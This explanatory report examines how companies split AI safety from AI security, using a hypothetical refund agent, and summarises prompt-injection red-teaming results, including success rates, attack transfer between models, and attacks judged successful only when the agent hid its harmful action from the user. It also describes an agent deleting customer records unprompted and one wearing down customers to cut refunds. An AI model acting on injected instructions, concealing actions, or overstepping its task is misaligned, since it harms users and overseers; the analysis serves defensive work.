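# AI safety and AI security in enterprise risk management: where the boundary lies and who owns each side

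## What do AI safety and AI security mean, and why do companies separate them?

Companies that deploy artificial intelligence usually divide its risks into safety and security. AI safety means preventing an AI system from harming people or the world around it. AI security means protecting the system, its data and the other systems it connects to. The two come from separate research fields, and companies tend to assign them to separate departments. People disagree about whether safety covers harm from deliberate misuse and whether a security problem requires an attacker.

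An AI agent is a system in which an AI model takes actions through tools, such as sending email or changing records. An online retailer might use one for customer service, letting it read customers' messages, look up their orders, issue refunds and edit the customer database. If a customer asked how to get a stain out of a sofa cover and the agent recommended mixing bleach with an ammonia cleaner, which gives off toxic gas, nearly everyone would call that a safety failure. They would call it a security failure if a thief got hold of the agent's database password and copied every customer's name, address and order history.

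Now suppose that during a routine refund the agent classifies several thousand customer records as duplicates and deletes them. Nobody told it to do this, and nobody attacked the system. The deletion harms customers, who can no longer show what they bought, and that suggests a safety problem. But the retailer has also lost data that its security team is supposed to protect. People who work on AI risk disagree about whether this case belongs to safety or security.

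### Working definitions

AI security is easier to define than AI safety. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, a news report from February 2025, found that experts agree AI security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacks, data breaches and poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from. They disagreed about safety. Some used the term to mean that a system works reliably, as when a self-driving car stops at a red light, while others also included preventing biased decisions and deepfakes. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) likewise describes a research field with no consensus on what makes a topic count as AI safety.

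The difference exists partly because AI security inherited a checklist from information security: confidentiality, integrity and availability, known as the CIA triad. For the refund agent, confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the order histories, integrity means that nobody changes them without permission, and availability means that the agent and its database work when customers need them. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) starts from the triad and adds accountability, because agents act with permissions that people delegate to them.

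Safety also has an older engineering meaning, though AI researchers have not always kept to it. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) uses the definition from safety-critical systems engineering, where safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) uses a shorter definition from Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety concerns the system's harmful effects on its environment and security concerns the environment's harmful effects on the system.

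Khlaaf also separates safety from alignment, the effort to make a system's goals match human intentions and values. She argues that matching an intention is a requirement like any other, and that a system can meet its requirements and still do harm. If the retailer wants fewer refunds, and the agent achieves this by wearing down confused customers until they give up, the agent has done what its owner intended but still has a safety problem.

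Published definitions differ most clearly on deliberate misuse. In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (NVIDIA, 2025) classifies misuse as a security issue. So if a customer persuades the refund agent to write a fraudulent email, that is a safety failure under the first definition and a security failure under the second.

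These arguments often involve two kinds of manipulation, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, and the fraudulent email could be an example. A prompt injection is a set of instructions, hidden in material a model reads, that makes the model act for an attacker and against its user. For example, a complaint letter might include a line in white text telling the agent to approve the largest possible refund. Such tricks work because the underlying technology does not inherently distinguish instructions from data, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained in 2025.

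Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail, but cybersecurity and AI use the term differently. In cybersecurity, Khlaaf points out, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, the term has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs. A company that orders "AI red teaming" could receive either service, and a staged attack would not show whether its model produces harmful outputs.

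### Accidents and forgers

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by whether the harm is intended. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks while keeping its confidentiality, integrity and availability.

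Alice sends Bob a message *m*, such as "refund 20 dollars". Noise on the line may garble it, so she also sends a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number that anyone can compute from the message using a public formula. Bob receives a message *m′*, computes CRC(*m′*) and compares it with *S*. If noise has changed the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ, and Bob will know to ask Alice to send it again.

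Then a forger, Eve, intercepts the message. She changes it to "refund 2,000 dollars" and sends it with the correct checksum for the new text. The checksum matches, so Bob pays. To stop Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Eve can still change the message, but she cannot compute the matching code without *k*.

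A message garbled by noise and one forged by an attacker may look exactly alike to the recipient, but they need different defences because different processes produced them. A checksum works well against noise but does not stop an attacker who knows how checksums work. Current AI systems need both kinds of defence. Rescorla (2026) observes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that these systems can misbehave badly with no adversary present, and that attackers can also construct inputs that produce the results they want.

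The analogy breaks down in one place. A keyed code catches noise as well as forgery, so Alice could drop the checksum and lose little, but good security does not ensure that the refund agent is safe. Bob's check works because a correct message exists, the one Alice sent. The bleach advice has no original to compare it with, and it may have travelled unaltered over an encrypted connection from the right model to the right customer. Elsewhere in the paper, Lin and colleagues hold that neither safety nor security can make up for a lack of the other.

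*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agents, adopts their definitions but arranges its chapters by shared defences, placing safety beside robustness and security beside privacy.

### How the fields grew apart

Lin and colleagues trace the vocabulary of AI safety to worries in the mid-2000s about two hypothetical kinds of system: artificial general intelligence, which would match people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would surpass them. The concern was that a powerful machine would have the wrong goals, and it had little to do with human attackers. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, applied the term to the machine-learning systems of the day. They focused on accidents, such as a system causing damage as a side effect of pursuing its goal, and acknowledged security as a close but distinct field.

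AI security came out of computer security, where analysis begins with an adversary. Lin and colleagues describe the elements as a valuable asset, someone who wants to steal or damage it, and a vulnerability that lets them. Researchers with this training saw machine learning models as another target. By 2012 some of them were publishing on how to poison support vector machines, a type of classifier much older than today's chatbots. Others later extracted private training data from trained models.

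Funders reinforced the separation. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on defending them against adversaries, while DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded that work under another programme. They also searched a 2023 technical report by Meta on one of its Llama language models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" only five times, never in connection with AI security. Word counts are a crude measure, but a gap that large is probably not due to chance.

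Other industries separated safety from security long before AI, for practical reasons. In aviation, as Qi and colleagues describe, safety specialists work on aircraft standards and flight procedures, while security specialists work on passenger screening and cockpit doors. In the nuclear industry, American officials often found it easier to share safety technology with foreign governments than security technology, because explaining how a plant protects itself can expose its weak points. (Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both ideas, so negotiators had to specify which they meant.) Similarly, a company can publish how often its chatbot gives bad advice more comfortably than it can publish a list of unfixed vulnerabilities.

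Merging safety and security under one name also has a drawback, because companies can neglect whichever one goes unmentioned. American medical device makers already worked under a risk-management framework for safety, yet the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to get them to consider cybersecurity explicitly, and Congress passed legislation on it in 2022.

### Which term contains the other

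Some writers avoid the split by defining one term to include the other. Bengio and colleagues include malicious misuse in safety, and Khlaaf gives an argument for doing so. In her terms, a hazard is any condition that can lead to harm, and a threat can be treated as one type of hazard. A safety assessment that lists hazards thoroughly will therefore cover attackers too. This works well for an attack that injures someone, such as the hijacking of a car, but less well for the theft of a model, because in a theft the system itself doesn't harm anyone.

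Security people reverse this hierarchy. Thacker (2023), in *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues*, uses AI security as the overarching term. It includes alignment, which he describes as preventing AI from killing us, and safety, which he limits to stopping a model from saying harmful things. The short blog post proposes these labels without defending the hierarchy at any length. But Thacker is right that people cannot apply for the right job, or find the right research, if the same words describe different work.

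*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) takes the more unusual position that most of what laws and company frameworks now call safety is really security, because it enforces a boundary that the developer set. Under this definition, safety would cover the whole deployed system and involve accountability to society. If the refund agent never exceeds its refund limit, the retailer has evidence that its own rule holds, but the limit was never meant to establish whether customers come to harm.

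Qi and colleagues do not endorse one definition over another; their concern is that people who use different definitions will misunderstand each other. They imagine academics who call for "AI safety" rules and assume the term includes security, while policymakers interpret it more narrowly and leave security out. The same misunderstanding can occur between a board that approves an AI safety policy and the managers who carry it out.

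### What the label settles inside a company

Whether a company calls a risk "safety" or "security" has consequences, starting with who answers for it. The accountable owner is the one person who answers for a risk, as distinct from the people who work on it. Knostic, which sells AI security tools, describes a common confusion in which security leaders assume they own anything called "AI security", legal and privacy teams move towards "AI safety" because that is where the liability lies, and product teams keep shipping without a clear mandate from either. Some companies have appointed a chief AI officer to run AI strategy and often AI governance, meaning the rules, approvals and accountable people that determine how the company may use AI. In Knostic's view, budgets and teams still mostly remain in their old silos.

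In *AI Security vs. AI Safety*, Sprague instead gives both jobs to the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive who runs a company's security programme. Sprague is chief executive of HackerOne, which sells testing to CISOs, and Knostic sells to them as well, so both accounts show what positions exist but are weak evidence of how companies behave. *For Policy's Sake* is by a lawyer with less to sell, who works on AI governance at a large European corporation. The lawyer found the distinction useful in talking to policy teams that had to assign accountability, but conceded that it might also make teams more isolated from each other. The consultancy Deloitte says that no single function can manage all of AI's risks from end to end, but that sharing them should not leave it unclear who is accountable.

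The department that owns a control pays for it, but the choice to label that control "safety" or "security" can be almost arbitrary. For example, a rule that an agent may never refund more than the customer paid protects equally well against model errors and fraud. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) makes the general point that whether such a constraint counts as a safety or a security requirement depends on the source of risk one has in mind, not on how the rule is written. The safety and security departments could therefore each reasonably expect the other to pay for it.

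The label also determines which tests a system must pass before release. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* lists the typical methods. Safety engineers analyse how components might fail and with what effects, and assemble a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in its setting. Security engineers model threats and run penetration tests, in which authorised testers simulate an attack. The agent that deletes records could pass a narrow version of either review. Its passwords and network connections are secure, so penetration testers would find nothing, and a safety reviewer who read only its replies to customers would find them polite and accurate.

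When the records vanish, someone has to choose an incident procedure. A security team would start by looking for an intruder, revoking the agent's credentials and preserving the logs. A team that treats the event as a safety failure would start with the agent's instructions and permissions, and with the customers who have lost their proof of purchase. The retailer needs all of this done within hours. If it hasn't already decided how to classify an unprompted deletion, it will have to do so while the agent is still running.

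## What test decides whether a risk is safety or security?

People use at least four tests, often without naming the one they are applying. Under the intent test, accidents are safety problems and attacks are security problems. Under the object test, protecting the world from the system is safety, and protecting the system from the world is security. Under the design test, harm is a safety problem if the system worked as its makers intended and a security problem if an attacker made it behave differently. Under the property test, any loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability is a security problem, whatever caused it.

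Engineers disagreed about the meanings of "safety" and "security" long before companies deployed chatbots. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, compared definitions from the power grid, nuclear power and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. Karanikas (2018), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security*, reviewed the literature on both fields and called the opinions in it "somewhat confusing and partially contradictory".

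### Who proposes each test

Lin and colleagues give the most exact version of the intent test, defining safety in terms of unintended harm and security in terms of intentional attacks. Their definition of safety covers harm to institutions as well as to individuals and environments, so a company harmed by its own system's mistake has had a safety failure. The adversary in their definition of security can be a hacker, a criminal organisation, a state or a malicious insider.

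Karanikas reports that Burns, McDermid and Dobson used a version of this test in 1992, based on whether anyone intended the harmful consequences. The University of York's guidance on robots and autonomous systems, *Impact of security on safety*, also treats security as preventing loss from malicious causes.

Qi and colleagues set out the object test under the heading "objectives of protection". Safety means preventing harm "that a system might inflict upon the external environment", as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian or a chatbot produces toxic text. Security means protecting the system itself "against harm and exploitation from malicious external actors", such as people who poison its training data or extract its private records. An engineering paper, *Towards Experimental Assessment of Security Threats*, uses a simpler version that leaves out malice, much like Bloomfield and Rushby's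 definition. The two versions lead to different classifications when a system damages itself by accident.

For the design test, the security vendor Knostic suggests asking what happens when the system behaves exactly as designed. The company has a safety problem if the system does so "and still produces harmful outcomes", and a security problem if an attacker is making it deviate from its intended behavior. Knostic gives no evidence for the test, but the safety half agrees with Khlaaf's point that a system can meet its requirements and still do harm. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993), a survey of how different engineering traditions handle systems that must not fail, made the same point thirty years earlier. It cites a study by Lutz of faults found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of the 197 faults that could have had significant or catastrophic effects, only 3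 were coding errors, and the other 194 came from the specifications of functions and interfaces.

The property test treats a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability (the CIA triad) as a security problem even if nobody intended it. Karanikas found this test in a white paper by ABB, an industrial technology company, which counted unwanted penetration, interference with proper operation and inappropriate access to confidential information as security problems "regardless of motivation". Common practice seems to be similar. Kort and Rudina observe in *The Security for Safety Problem in Cyberphysical Systems* (2015), a paper from the security company Kaspersky Lab, that people usually class a software bug as an information security matter if it can violate information security, even without outside interference.

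France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, disagrees. Its *Cybersécurité des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle* defines AI cybersecurity by the same three properties, but only in the face of an attacker ("face à un attaquant"). It classifies wrong answers and hallucinations, the false statements that a model makes up, as safety issues. Under ANSSI's definition, a risk must therefore pass both the property test and the intent test to count as security.

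### Four cases

Where a harm originates and who suffers it are separate questions, and combining them gives four kinds of case. The examples again use the online retailer and its refund agent.

| | Harm to the system or its owner | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | During a routine clean-up, the agent deletes the retailer's own price files. | The agent wrongly tells a customer that a herbal remedy is safe to take with her blood-thinning pills. |
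| Attack | A thief copies the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and so has the whole model. | A swindler gets the agent to write letters that trick strangers into revealing their bank details. |

The SEMA (System, Environment, Malicious, Accidental) framework uses a similar pair of distinctions. As Karanikas summarises it, security risks are malicious and threaten the system from outside, while safety risks are accidental and threaten the environment from within the system. These definitions cover the stolen weights and the medical advice but leave the other two cases unlabelled, and those are the two that the rival tests classify differently.

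| Test | Medical advice | Stolen weights | Swindler's letters | Deleted price files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Safety | Security | Security | Safety |
| Object, with malice required for security | Safety | Security | Safety for the harm, security for any breach | Neither, if the files are part of the system |
| Object, with no mention of malice | Safety | Security | Safety | Security |
| Design | Safety | Security | Depends on whether he had to trick the agent | Safety if the agent was working as intended, otherwise neither |
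| Property | Safety | Security | Safety, if no data leaked or changed | Security |

Wrong medical advice is Lin and colleagues' own example of a safety failure: a model gives it because of gaps in its training data, and a user relies on it. Nobody attacked the system, the person who suffers is an outsider, and no information leaked or disappeared. The theft of the weights is just as clear, since an attacker has taken something valuable and confidential from its owner. (It fits Knostic's one-line test a little awkwardly, because copying a model doesn't change how it behaves. Knostic gets to the right answer by also listing theft among the things security must prevent.)

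The swindler's letters are harder to classify. He meant to do harm, which is enough for Lin and colleagues to classify the letters as a security risk. But the retailer's system is undamaged, its data is untouched, and the people who lose money have never dealt with the retailer. A security team that checks only for stolen, altered or blocked data will find nothing wrong.

The answers reverse for the deleted price files. Nobody intended the deletion, so it is a safety failure under the intent test, although no customer was hurt and a safety team may not have considered price files. It is a security failure under the property test because the retailer has lost data it needs. The deletion might be neither under Qi and colleagues' wording, since it involves no malicious actor and no harm to the outside world.

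### When nobody knows the intent

The main problem with the intent test is that a company often has to act before it knows what anyone intended. Suppose the retailer finds its customers' addresses on a public web page. A thief may have put them there, or the agent may have saved a file in the wrong folder. Either way, the retailer must take the addresses down and tell the customers before it finds out which happened.

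Air crashes raise the same difficulty. In 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 deliberately flew it into a mountain. The intent test clearly makes this a security event, and Karanikas finds it strange that the authorities investigated it as a safety event. But investigators have to start work before anyone knows what the crew intended.

The best argument for the test is that accidents and attacks need different remedies even when they look alike, as with the checksum and the secret key. Rushby gives an example from operating systems, in which a low-priority task locks a file that an urgent task needs, so the urgent task has to wait. If this happens innocently, the operating system can let the low-priority task finish and release the file. If the low-priority task is malicious, waiting is useless, and the system must abort it and undo its work.

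Rushby adds in passing, however, that the system must also abort a task that is merely broken. The right remedy therefore depends on whether the task will ever release the file, which the operator can find out without knowing anyone's motive. Intent is useful here mainly for predicting behaviour. Unlike a fault, an attacker will change tactics when a defence blocks him, which is also why the two fields measure failure differently. This makes the intent test better for planning than for handling an incident in progress. Lin and colleagues want the distinction chiefly for choosing defences, and a company can list possible accidents and attacks well before it has suffered either.

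Some intentions are also hard to classify as malicious or benign. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area between adversarial and non-adversarial use, because casual users sometimes feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into offensive posts in 2016. Similarly, a customer who gets the refund agent to write a rude poem about the retailer probably wants to amuse his friends, but the poem still embarrasses the retailer.

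Karanikas partly solves this problem by considering the outcome a person intended rather than whether the action was deliberate. Many accidents begin with a deliberate action that later turns out to be wrong. The engineer who gave the agent permission to delete duplicate files acted on purpose but did not want to lose the price files, so the loss is still an accident. The test helps less with the poem, because the customer wanted the poem but may never have thought about whether it would hurt anyone.

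The word "unintended" is also ambiguous, because the definition of safety doesn't specify whose intention counts. The swindler intended to harm the strangers, but the developer and the retailer did not. By the retailer's intention, the letters are an unintended harmful outcome and therefore a safety failure. Lin and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by classifying misuse by the user's intention, and they list the deliberate use of a chatbot to produce disinformation or malicious code under security. That gives a definite answer, but it stretches the meaning of an attack on the system. If the agent writes any letter a customer asks for, the swindler had no defence to break and used the system in the ordinary way, though for a bad purpose.

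### Accidents that hurt the owner

The object test avoids questions about motive only if its definition of security leaves out malice. Qi and colleagues include malice, so the deletion of the price files can fall outside both of their categories. If the definition drops malice, the deletion becomes a security problem, but so do many events that security teams have never handled. Karanikas mentions the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, in which the environment both started the accident and was harmed by it. If security means protecting a system from its environment, whatever the cause, the tsunami that hit the plant was a security event and the radiation that escaped was a safety event.

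Qi and colleagues could reply that the owner's property is part of the outside world. When they describe how a breach leads to harm, they include "valuable assets associated with the systems" in the operating environment, alongside the users. If the price files are such an asset, deleting them harms that environment and belongs to safety. Traditional safety engineering supports this reading. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, give the field's dominant definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Rushby also counts property damage among the mishaps that safety engineers try to prevent, and mentions the accidental destruction of a launch vehicle, which harms its owner first.

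So the answer depends on what the retailer counts as part of the system. If the system includes the database, the deletion is damage to the system, and Qi and colleagues' definitions don't cover it. If the system is only the model and its instructions, the database is a neighbouring asset and the deletion is a safety failure. Neither choice is wrong, but two departments that choose differently will classify the same deletion differently.

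Insiders raise the same question about boundaries. Qi and colleagues write of malicious external actors, but Karanikas points out that attacks can also come from within, citing Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister killed by two of her own bodyguards in 1984. This is less of a problem for a computer system than it looks, because a dishonest employee is inside the company but outside the software. A boundary drawn around the software alone therefore makes him an external actor. It also puts the database outside the system, and the retailer can't redraw the boundary for each case to get the answer it prefers.

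Qi and colleagues have a better answer for attacks that hurt outsiders. They describe a chain in which an adversary compromises some property of the system, which then behaves abnormally and harms people or assets. The compromise is a security failure, and the resulting harm falls within safety. If the swindler had to defeat a safeguard to get his letters, the retailer can ask its security team to investigate how he did it and its safety team to investigate how the letters affected their recipients. The drawback is that both teams are responsible for every successful attack on a system that can hurt people.

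The test also doesn't specify what counts as harm to the world. Under the older definition, an agent that refused refunds more often in some neighbourhoods than in others would probably have no safety problem, because it wouldn't damage anyone's health or property in the usual sense. Fearnley and Habli argue that AI has stretched the concept of safety to include other kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and threats to human existence, and milder harms, such as effects on mental wellbeing. They take no side on whether this is progress. Two people at a company can agree that safety protects outsiders and still disagree about whether the refund pattern is a safety matter.

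### Working as designed

The design test covers harm that a team looking for faults or intruders can easily miss. An agent that saves money by wearing down confused customers has no bug, and nobody has broken into it. The spacecraft figures suggest that such problems are common in complex systems, since nearly all the serious faults lay in what the specifications called for. The figures come from two space missions several decades ago, and nobody should expect the same proportions in a chatbot. But they make it hard to argue that a system is safe because it does what its specification says.

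The test doesn't cover plain malfunctions. If the agent was supposed to remove duplicate files and instead removed the only copies, it wasn't functioning as intended, so the deletion isn't a safety problem under the test. It isn't a security problem either, because no attacker caused it. The test would also exclude a self-driving car that brakes too late because of a faulty sensor, which most people would consider an obvious safety failure.

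Elsewhere in the same article, Knostic describes safety as concerned with a system that "is doing what it was allowed to do", and the agent did have permission to delete files. Knostic also says that safety engineering assumes accidents and looks for ways a system might fail in normal use. On this reading, a malfunction belongs to safety and the gap closes, but only because everything without an attacker counts as safety, which is the intent test again.

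The phrase "as designed" is harder to apply to AI models than to ordinary software. ANSSI defines an AI system as one in which at least one component contains a model produced by statistical learning from data. Nobody wrote a rule telling the refund agent which herbal remedies are safe with which pills. When it gives the wrong answer, two engineers can agree about what happened but disagree about what the design was. One can fairly say that the agent malfunctioned, and the other that it produced the kind of text its training made likely.

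Knostic gives the hard case of a coding assistant, which writes and edits software and often has access to passwords and production systems. If a malicious extension hijacks the assistant and makes it leak secrets, Knostic calls the incident both a safety problem, because the company using the assistant trusted it too much, and a security problem, because that trust was too easy to hijack. This is a sensible way to find the causes of an incident, but it works less well for assigning the incident to one department, because almost any successful attack on an agent can be divided in the same way.

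### How much counts as integrity

A company can apply the property test without knowing the cause, which gives it a practical advantage over the other tests. The price files are missing, so the retailer has lost availability and can start restoring them from a backup, whether the cause was an intruder, the agent or an employee's mistake.

The weakness of this test is that it can count every software bug as a security failure. A program that crashes is unavailable, and one that adds up an order wrongly has produced bad data, which someone could call a loss of integrity. If integrity is defined loosely enough, even the advice about the herbal remedy becomes a security failure, because the customer received incorrect information. The security team would then own nearly everything that can go wrong with software, including faults it has no training to find. Kort and Rudina, though they work for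 a security company, think that bugs which violate information security without any outside interference would be better called "information safety".

Defenders of the test can answer by defining integrity more narrowly. The usual definition, that nobody changes data without permission, is not quite enough, because the refund agent had permission to change the files. Rushby describes a stricter definition that Clark and Wilson proposed for commercial systems in 1987. Under it, important data may change only through certified procedures, and different people must authorise the different steps of a larger action, so that the person who approves a purchase is not the one who chose the supplier.

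The retailer could apply both rules to its agent by allowing bulk deletions only through a checked procedure and requiring a second person's approval. If the agent then deleted the price files some other way, it would violate integrity, even though it held a valid password and nobody meant any harm. Bad medical advice would not violate integrity, because it changes no protected data. This version of the test still covers accidents but no longer covers every mistake.

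Availability is harder to narrow. A customer who can't reach the agent has lost access to it whatever the cause, and Rushby classes unavailability under dependability, a broader engineering tradition that includes reliability. In many companies, security teams and the engineers who keep systems running already share responsibility for availability, so the overlap may be a weaker objection than it first appears. Still, the property test alone isn't enough to separate the two jobs.

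ANSSI's requirement of an attacker is the most direct way to keep bugs out of security, but the agency's own examples include bugs that create security risks. In one, an AI system that labels an organisation's documents by sensitivity gets some wrong, so those documents get too little protection and the organisation may lose confidentiality. In another, a coding assistant writes vulnerable code that goes into live applications. In a third, a system that turns plain-language requests into firewall rules makes the rules too lax. An attacker may later exploit the bad code or the weak firewall, but the original fault in each case is a malfunction.

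ANSSI generally treats malfunctions as a safety matter and deals with them only where they could affect cybersecurity. That limit is workable for an agency with a fixed remit. A retailer would find it harder to apply, because someone has to recognise that a wrong label on a document will matter to security, and the person who first sees the label may well be on another team. The problem also arises outside AI. Karanikas gives the example of a safety event in which a failed component starts a fire that then destroys the surveillance cameras.

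### Recording the facts behind the label

Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet proposed SEMA as a reference on which each sector could place its own use of "safety" and "security", rather than as a single definition for every sector to adopt. People from different sectors could then see where they meant different things. A company can do something similar in its list of risks by recording where each harm comes from and who suffers it, next to the word "safety" or "security". The entry for the lost price files would then read "accident, harm to the owner". The entry for the leaked addresses could start with "origin unknown" until the investigation ends, so that the response would not have to wait for agreement on the label.

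Some controls need both departments, however carefully the company records the risk. Ruault, Kolski and colleagues (2016), in *Résilience intégrée de la sécurité et de la sûreté des systèmes*, repeat an example from Piètre-Cambacédès about a building's doors, which should stay open in an accident so that people can escape but stay shut against intruders. A safety department working alone would specify doors that are open by default, a security department would specify the opposite, and each would be right about its own risk. Ruault and colleagues conclude that engineers have to find a design that meets both requirements, and that the building's operators need to know about the conflict.

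## Why do the two fields measure failure differently?

Suppose one message in a million makes the refund agent wrongly pay out $2,000. A safety team would ask how often customers send such a message, while a security team would ask whether an attacker could find it. Qi and colleagues trace the difference to assumptions about where inputs come from. Accidents happen at fairly stable rates, so a team with enough data can estimate those rates, although rare surprises still occur. Attackers choose their inputs and keep changing tactics, so past frequencies are a poor guide to the next attack.

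### Average loss and worst loss

Safety work in machine learning usually tries to make the average loss as small as possible. Qi and colleagues describe the idea in words. In symbols, the developer looks for

min over *θ* of Σ *p*(*x*) · *L*(*θ*, *x*)

Here *x* is an input, such as a customer's message, and *p*(*x*) is the probability of that input in ordinary use. *θ* (theta) stands for everything the developer can adjust, mainly the model's weights. The loss, *L*(*θ*, *x*), measures how bad the result is when a system with settings *θ* receives the input *x*. Σ means adding up over all possible inputs, which gives the expected loss, and "min over *θ*" means choosing the settings that make the expected loss smallest.

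Security work uses a different formula:

min over *θ* of max over *x* in *A* of *L*(*θ*, *x*)

*A* is the set of inputs that an attacker can send, and "max" selects the one that does the most damage. The developer chooses the settings knowing that an attacker will respond with the worst input available, which mathematicians call a minimax game. The probabilities no longer appear because it doesn't matter how rarely an honest customer would have sent that input.

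If the agent has no other faults, its expected loss per message is 0.000001 × 2,000 dollars, or a fifth of a cent. A retailer that receives a million messages a year should expect about one such mistake a year, and could reasonably accept the cost. The maximum loss per message is 2,000 dollars. An attacker who knows which message triggers the mistake will send only that message, and a thousand copies would cost the retailer 2 million dollars.

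The two formulas also favour different repairs. If engineers retrain the agent so that only one message in two million triggers the fault, they halve the expected loss but don't change the maximum. If they require a person to approve any refund above 50 dollars, the maximum falls to 50 dollars, whatever message the attacker finds.

The contrast is less sharp in practice. Expected loss depends on severity as well as frequency, so a large enough disaster can account for most of it even if it is very unlikely, and safety engineers do worry about such events. Security testers can't try every possible message, so they report the worst result they found, and a worse one may exist.

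### Many tries at a small chance

An attacker who doesn't know the right message can keep guessing. Suppose each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working and the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. Each try fails with probability 0.999, so 5,000 tries all fail with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, which is about 0.7%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

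1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

The attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding after about 693 tries. If the retailer could reliably cut him off after 20, his chance would be about 2%. A limit on attempts can therefore protect the agent without improving the model.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. If an attacker can subvert one of ten kinds of task on 1% of attempts and the other nine never, the average success rate is still 1 in 1,000, but an attacker who makes 5,000 attempts on a randomly chosen task has only about a one in ten chance of succeeding.

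Measured success rates show a similar pattern. For Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested the independence assumption on one small open model and found that repeated attempts were close to independent, but less so when the attacker sent the same prompt again. The formula is a reasonable first estimate for planning, but a company should replace it with measured rates for many attempts when it can get them.

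### What attackers found in a public competition

The best-documented evidence on agents comes from a public red-teaming competition hosted by Gray Swan, an AI security company, and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyze the results. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attack attempts on 13 models, with at least one success against each model.

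*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attack attempts by 464 people after removing duplicates, of which 8,648, or about 3.2%, succeeded. Each participant controlled one piece of material that an agent would read, such as an email or a web page, and tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no sign of what had happened.

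Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%, a seventeenfold difference. But participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37, less than a threefold difference. Successes against each model also grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was little sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

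Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, which gave the most useful result for the one-in-a-million argument. Attacks that had broken one of the Claude or GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time. They didn't work every time, partly because a model can respond differently to the same input. For Opus 4.5, having a working attack therefore raised an attacker's odds from 1 in 200 to at least 1 in 2. The attacks that broke Opus 4.5 also succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. An attacker can therefore look for a working attack on someone else's system, where the retailer's limit on attempts doesn't apply.

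Dziemian and colleagues call these percentages an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because participants had unusual knowledge. They could see the whole conversation before they attacked, and they knew exactly which action to aim for. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often criminals succeed, and the bound doesn't cover an attacker who adapts over a longer exchange. Effort was also uneven, and a few skilled participants contributed a large share of the successes.

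The models in that round are now old. The competition has continued, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. In July 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on 1,130 attacks from a later set of scenarios and estimated an attacker's chance of success at 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. It also ran an automated attacker against the model in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each and no extra safeguards. The attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts and at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Independent attempts at that rate would have succeeded in about 27 scenarios, so the weaknesses seem to be concentrated in certain tasks. Against the previous model, Opus 4.8, the attacker succeeded in 7.03% of attempts and in 23 scenarios. Newer models can therefore be much harder to attack and still fail in some scenarios when the attacker is persistent.

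### When one aim costs the other

Improving a system's worst-case performance can worsen its average performance. The classic example is adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues described in 2017. For each training example, the developer looks for the small alteration that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the altered version. The method minimises the worst loss an attacker could cause by slightly altering each example, averaged over ordinary examples.

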